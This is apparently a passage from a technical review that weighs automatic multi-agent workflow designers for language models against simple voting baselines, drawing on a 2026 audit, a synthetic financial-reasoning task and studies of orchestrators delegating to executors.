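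A useful test also needs far more than ten problems. Suppose the designer succeeds on 7% of problems where the best fixed structure fails, and fails on 3% where that structure succeeds. The designer then leads by 4 points, and it takes about 240 problems to bring the margin of error down to 4 points. With the 30 AIME problems from a single year, the margin is about 11 points. Running the three structures four times each on 240 problems costs about as much as 7,300 single-agent runs, or $73 if a run costs one cent.

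### Choosers against simple rules

Published work shows why comparisons with fixed and random choices are both necessary. *Expanding LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a router to decide where a model should restart its reasoning. The router beat random placement in all 25 repetitions but did no better than always restarting at the last position. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026), debaters that read two randomly chosen peers each round were more accurate on average than debaters whose peers were chosen by an adaptive or learned method, and they used a similar number of tokens.

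In *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared one fixed workflow with ScoreFlow, which writes a new workflow for each problem. They took the fixed workflows from an AFlow search. The last two columns count a problem as solved if any of five attempts is right.

| Benchmark | Best fixed workflow | ScoreFlow | Best workflow run five times | Five best workflows, one run each |
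|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 90.3% | 91.5% | 92.5% | 93.9% |
| HumanEval | 99.2% | 98.9% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| GSM8K | 96.6% | 97.8% | 96.9% | 97.4% |
| MATH | 82.9% | 84.4% | 83.4% | 87.0% |

Writing a new workflow for every problem gained 0.9 points on average. On DROP, an oracle that picks the best of five workflows for each problem scored 3.6 points higher than the best single workflow. Rerunning the best workflow gave 2.2 of those points, so more than half of the apparent room for improvement was luck. On MATH, rerunning gave only 0.5 of 4.1 points, which suggests that the five workflows solve partly different problems.

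Wang and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit of per-problem design comes from repeated attempts rather than from different structures. Their figures support this for DROP but not for GSM8K, where ScoreFlow scored above both sets of five attempts.

### The audit of six automatic systems

The broadest test of automatic design against a strong single agent is the June 2026 audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues. It covers DyLAN, MAS-Zero, ADAS, AFlow, MaAS and MAS-Orchestra. ADAS and AFlow search for one workflow per benchmark, while the other four adapt to each problem. Zixuan Ke, the first author of MAS-Orchestra and MAS-Zero, led the audit, so it was not led by someone unsympathetic to either system.

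Each system ran with GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5 and, in most cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The baseline was a vote among five samples from the same model. The first four benchmarks were GPQA, the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Maths), real software bugs from SWE-Bench Lite, and BrowseComp-Plus. The table shows the GPT-5 results, with the highest-scoring automatic system in each row. Costs are for the whole test and include any search or training.

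| Benchmark | Vote | Cost | Best automatic system | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 87.4% | $46 | 87.0% (MaAS) | $39 |
| HLE-Maths | 33.9% | $116 | 38.2% (MAS-Zero) | $1,288 |
| SWE-Bench Lite | 57.1% | $286 | 56.0% (DyLAN) | $227 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 83.9% | $67 | 81.6% (MaAS) | $126 |

The best of the six systems beat the vote only on HLE-Maths. With GPT-5, five of the six beat the vote there by 0.7 to 4.3 points. MAS-Orchestra was more cost-effective than MAS-Zero, gaining 3.7 points at 1.3 times the vote's cost, compared with 4.3 points at eleven times the cost. With GPT-4o, which solved under 5% of these problems, every system scored below the vote. Jwalapuram and colleagues conclude that teams need a model with a minimum level of ability, which fits Ke and colleagues' finding that teams help most at the limit of what an executor can do.

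They put the extra cost at up to ten times the vote's, but it varied widely. On GPQA, MAS-Zero cost about 14 times as much as the vote with GPT-5 and 21 times with GPT-4o, while MaAS and MAS-Orchestra cost slightly less than the vote with both models. Part of the cost of ADAS and AFlow is a one-time search, so their cost per problem would fall as they are used on more problems.

The audit's claim that the vote consistently wins is too strong. With GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA, DyLAN scored 75.7% against 71.5% for the vote, at half the cost. With Gemini on HLE-Maths, MaAS scored 34.5% against 26.2% for the vote, at about the same cost, though MaAS had a program-writing step that the vote lacked. Roughly a hundred comparisons would produce some such results by chance, and the Gemini figures come from single runs. However, the vote's figures are the best scores across the different systems' entries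 rather than averages, which gives the vote a small advantage.

The audit measures whether automatic teams beat a vote. It doesn't include shuffled picks or an oracle, so the evidence about the designers' choices comes from the workflows they produced and from one other benchmark.

### A task with a known good team

The audit's four benchmarks may not need a team, so Jwalapuram and colleagues built Synthetic Multi-Hop Financial Reasoning (SMFR), a set of 588 test problems that divide naturally into parts. Each problem gives 30 days of share prices for several companies and the trades of two to six investors. Every investor also has one unfinished trade in the same company, and the task is to find which investor could have completed theirs first, or last, at a target profit.

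In one problem George, Kevin and Michael have sold Nvidia shares that they still have to buy, and each wants a profit of 1% on everything he has bought. George sold 64 shares at $184.84. His other trades made $957.00, and 1% of their cost is $526.27. The highest price he can pay is therefore

(64 × 184.84 + 957.00 − 526.27) / (64 × 1.01) = $189.67.

The price was low enough for George on 29 December 2025. It first met Michael's limit of $181.82 on 20 January and never met Kevin's limit of $165.97, so the answer is George. The three men's calculations don't depend on each other, but the steps for each man have to run in order.

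The auditors also designed a team by hand. One agent turns the question into a structured list of investors, targets and the rule for choosing the winner. A Python program then starts a separate chain for each investor, in which one agent extracts the trades and prices and another does the arithmetic. Ordinary code compares the dates and selects the winner.

With GPT-5, the vote scored 57.0% and cost $478, while the expert team scored 96.5% and cost $555. The best automatic system, MAS-Orchestra, scored 6.0 points higher than the vote at 1.9 times its cost, and DyLAN scored 4.3 points higher. MAS-Zero scored only 33.8% and cost $9,239. The expert team also raised GPT-OSS-120B from 26.1% to 36.1%, but it barely helped GPT-4o, which kept making retrieval and arithmetic errors.

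A much better team therefore existed, but none of the six systems found it. MAS-Orchestra and MaAS could not have built a separate chain for each investor, because MAS-Orchestra ran in a mode that allows at most one sub-agent from a list of four, and MaAS combines ready-made steps. ADAS, AFlow and MAS-Zero write or edit workflows as code, so they did not have this limit.

The result is weaker evidence that the task needs several agents. The experts knew the form of every question in advance, and their program did the final comparison without a model. The problems average about 4,300 tokens by the paper's estimate, so they fit easily in one context window. A single agent with the same list of steps and a Python tool might come close to 96.5%, but the audit didn't include one.

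### Signs that a designer isn't choosing

A builder can often tell from a designer's logs that it has stopped choosing, before paying for forced runs. MaAS learns from a reward that combines accuracy with a penalty for cost. It samples four workflows per problem, and if GPT-5 solves the problem with all four, they are equally accurate and only the cost penalty can steer the training. In GRPO, accuracy likewise provides no training signal when every attempt succeeds.

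On BrowseComp-Plus, where the options' costs differed a lot, MaAS settled on the cheapest, a single direct call. That call made up 74.2% of the steps it activated, and MaAS averaged 1.4 calls per question. On GPQA, where costs hardly differed, MaAS stayed near its starting mix, with each of six operators accounting for 11% to 24% of activations and an average of 6.0 calls per question. Using one cheap call can be reasonable, since one GPT-5 chain of thought scored 83.3% on BrowseComp-Plus, above MaAS's 81.6%, but a builder can make the same call every time without a trained network.

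MAS-Orchestra, by contrast, used debate or reflection on practically every problem, though it could also pick a single chain of thought or a vote. The table orders the benchmarks from easiest to hardest for one GPT-5 chain of thought.

| Benchmark | One chain of thought | Debate | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 87.1% | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 83.3% | 61.3% | 38.7% |
| SMFR | 48.5% | 28.9% | 71.1% |
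| SWE-Bench Lite | 43.9% | 43.7% | 56.0% |
| HLE-Maths | 29.9% | 79.2% | 20.8% |

The designer adapts to the kind of problem, with the share of debate ranging from 29% to 85%. Unlike the *MetaAgent-X* designer, however, it doesn't use cheaper structures on easier benchmarks. On GPQA with GPT-5, it cost nearly six times as much as a single chain of thought and scored 1.6 points lower.

Searched workflows can also reduce to simple voting. Jwalapuram and colleagues inspected the 14 final workflows that AFlow found with three models on five benchmarks. Seven were effectively three-sample votes, running one prompt three times and combining the answers, and four of those seven scored below the five-sample vote. In the ADAS runs, accuracy on the validation problems often peaked early in the search and then fell. With only 32 validation problems, each one changed accuracy by about three points, so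 a search that keeps the highest-scoring design will tend to pick one that scored well by luck. Jwalapuram and colleagues also learned from the ADAS developers that the original paper had tested all the candidates on the test set and reported the highest score.

Other logs in the audit show solvers that agree unanimously and verifiers that favour the first answer, both of which weaken ensembles. If the choice of team barely affects the answer, a designer can learn little from training about which team to choose.

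### Orchestrators that mishandle their executors' work

A designer that stays in charge while the executors work can also lose accuracy, even after dividing the problem sensibly. In November 2026, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues tested this in *Lost in Delegation* with questions that each required up to five independent facts, such as the release years of five books. A single agent could search the web. In the team, an orchestrator without a search tool sent subtasks to executors that had one, and all of them used the same model.

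The tests covered four models and four sets of questions, with each set split into facts from before and after the models' training data ends. When the orchestrator had to delegate, it did worse than the single agent in 21 of the 32 combinations, better in 10 and equally well in one. When it could also answer from memory, it did worse in 22. On older facts, the single agent and the orchestrator that had to delegate both averaged 77%. On newer facts, the single agent scored 75% and the orchestrator 66%.

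The orchestrators sometimes overruled executors that were right. In one run GPT-OSS-120B received the correct publication year of a novel, 2016, and rejected it in favor of 2022. Orchestrators challenged only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct answers outright, but they ordered the same task again after 6.4% of correct answers on older facts and 8.8% on newer ones. Each repeat runs another search for an answer the orchestrator already has.

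The instructions that orchestrators wrote probably hurt results more. When a user asked for the release year of a 2026 book called *The Night We Met*, GPT-5 told its executor to look up a song of that name. The executor correctly reported the song's year, 2015, which was the wrong answer for the book. When GPT-5 as orchestrator specified in its instructions what kind of work a newer title was, it was right only 4% to 6% of the time. A single agent also makes such guesses, but it sees the search results that contradict them.

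Simple instructions didn't reliably fix the problem. When executors had to report web pages they couldn't open, GPT-5's forced team improved from 35% to 44% on recent economic growth figures, still far below the single agent's 89%, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 73% to 64%. But the weakest model, Qwen3-30B, scored higher with forced delegation in six of its eight combinations. The question sets had only 12 to 120 prompts each, and the orchestrators had no training in delegation, so these results are better evidence about untrained orchestrators than about trained designers.

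### Replies to the audit

Defenders of automatic design can argue that some tests gave the designer too few options. Jwalapuram and colleagues gave AFlow three operators on every benchmark: a direct call, a chain of thought and a step that combines answers. A search limited to these can find little better than a vote. Other systems have more options. *OOPMAS* (2026), for example, generates the agents for each problem as well as the workflow, and can vary each agent's instructions, tools, model and temperature. More options make a good team possible but also make the search harder, and ADAS found no good team for SMFR although it can write any agent in code.

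The auditors also ran some systems outside the conditions their developers intended. Ke and colleagues trained their designer for AIME and GPQA on mathematics problems, with GPT-OSS-120B at its low reasoning setting. The auditors used medium reasoning, added other models and tested the designer on software bugs and financial questions. They also kept its limit of one sub-agent on BrowseComp-Plus, although Ke and colleagues had trained a separate designer for that benchmark, with a search agent and no limit on sub-agents. ADAS normally runs 30 rounds of search but got only five on SWE-Bench Lite with GPT-5, because of the cost. The auditors say they wanted to know how reliable these systems are with default settings. That is useful to a builder who downloads a designer, but the results don't show what a designer could learn in the builder's own setting.

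BrowseComp-Plus may also have been a different test in the audit. A single chain of thought scored 64% to 83% there, but 1.1% in Ke and colleagues' experiments, where it had no search tool. The audit's models probably received the relevant documents in their prompts, so the benchmark tested reading more than searching.

Papers on several later designers report better results. *MeterRouter* (2026), which chooses both the models and the connections between them within a budget, gives the most direct evidence that choosing a structure for each problem can help. It scored 7.0 points lower when its structure was fixed to a chain and 7.5 points lower when every agent was connected to every other, and its average cost was higher in both cases. Another fixed structure might do better than either of these.

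The *PRISM* designer raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 70.3% to 88.0%, using about four calls per question. Dat and colleagues compare PRISM with a single answer from one agent and with other designers, but not with a four-sample vote. Their results also suggest a risk of collapse. When they trained an earlier designer further on teams that had solved the training problems, its accuracy rose 6 points on GSM8K but fell 12.6 points on AQuA, a set of algebra questions.

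In *Meta-Agent*, Xu and Tai (2026) compare a vote with a system that writes a team from a description of the task and checks each agent before using it. With GPT-4o mini, the system averaged 82.7% over six benchmarks, compared with 76.0% for the vote and 80.3% for AFlow. But they ran it once, copied the baseline scores from AFlow's paper and didn't match the budgets. The system also seems to design a team for each kind of task rather than each problem, since their example is a team for completing Python functions in general. On DROP, removing the planning step lowered the score by 3.5 points, and removing the checks on new agents lowered it by 7.1.
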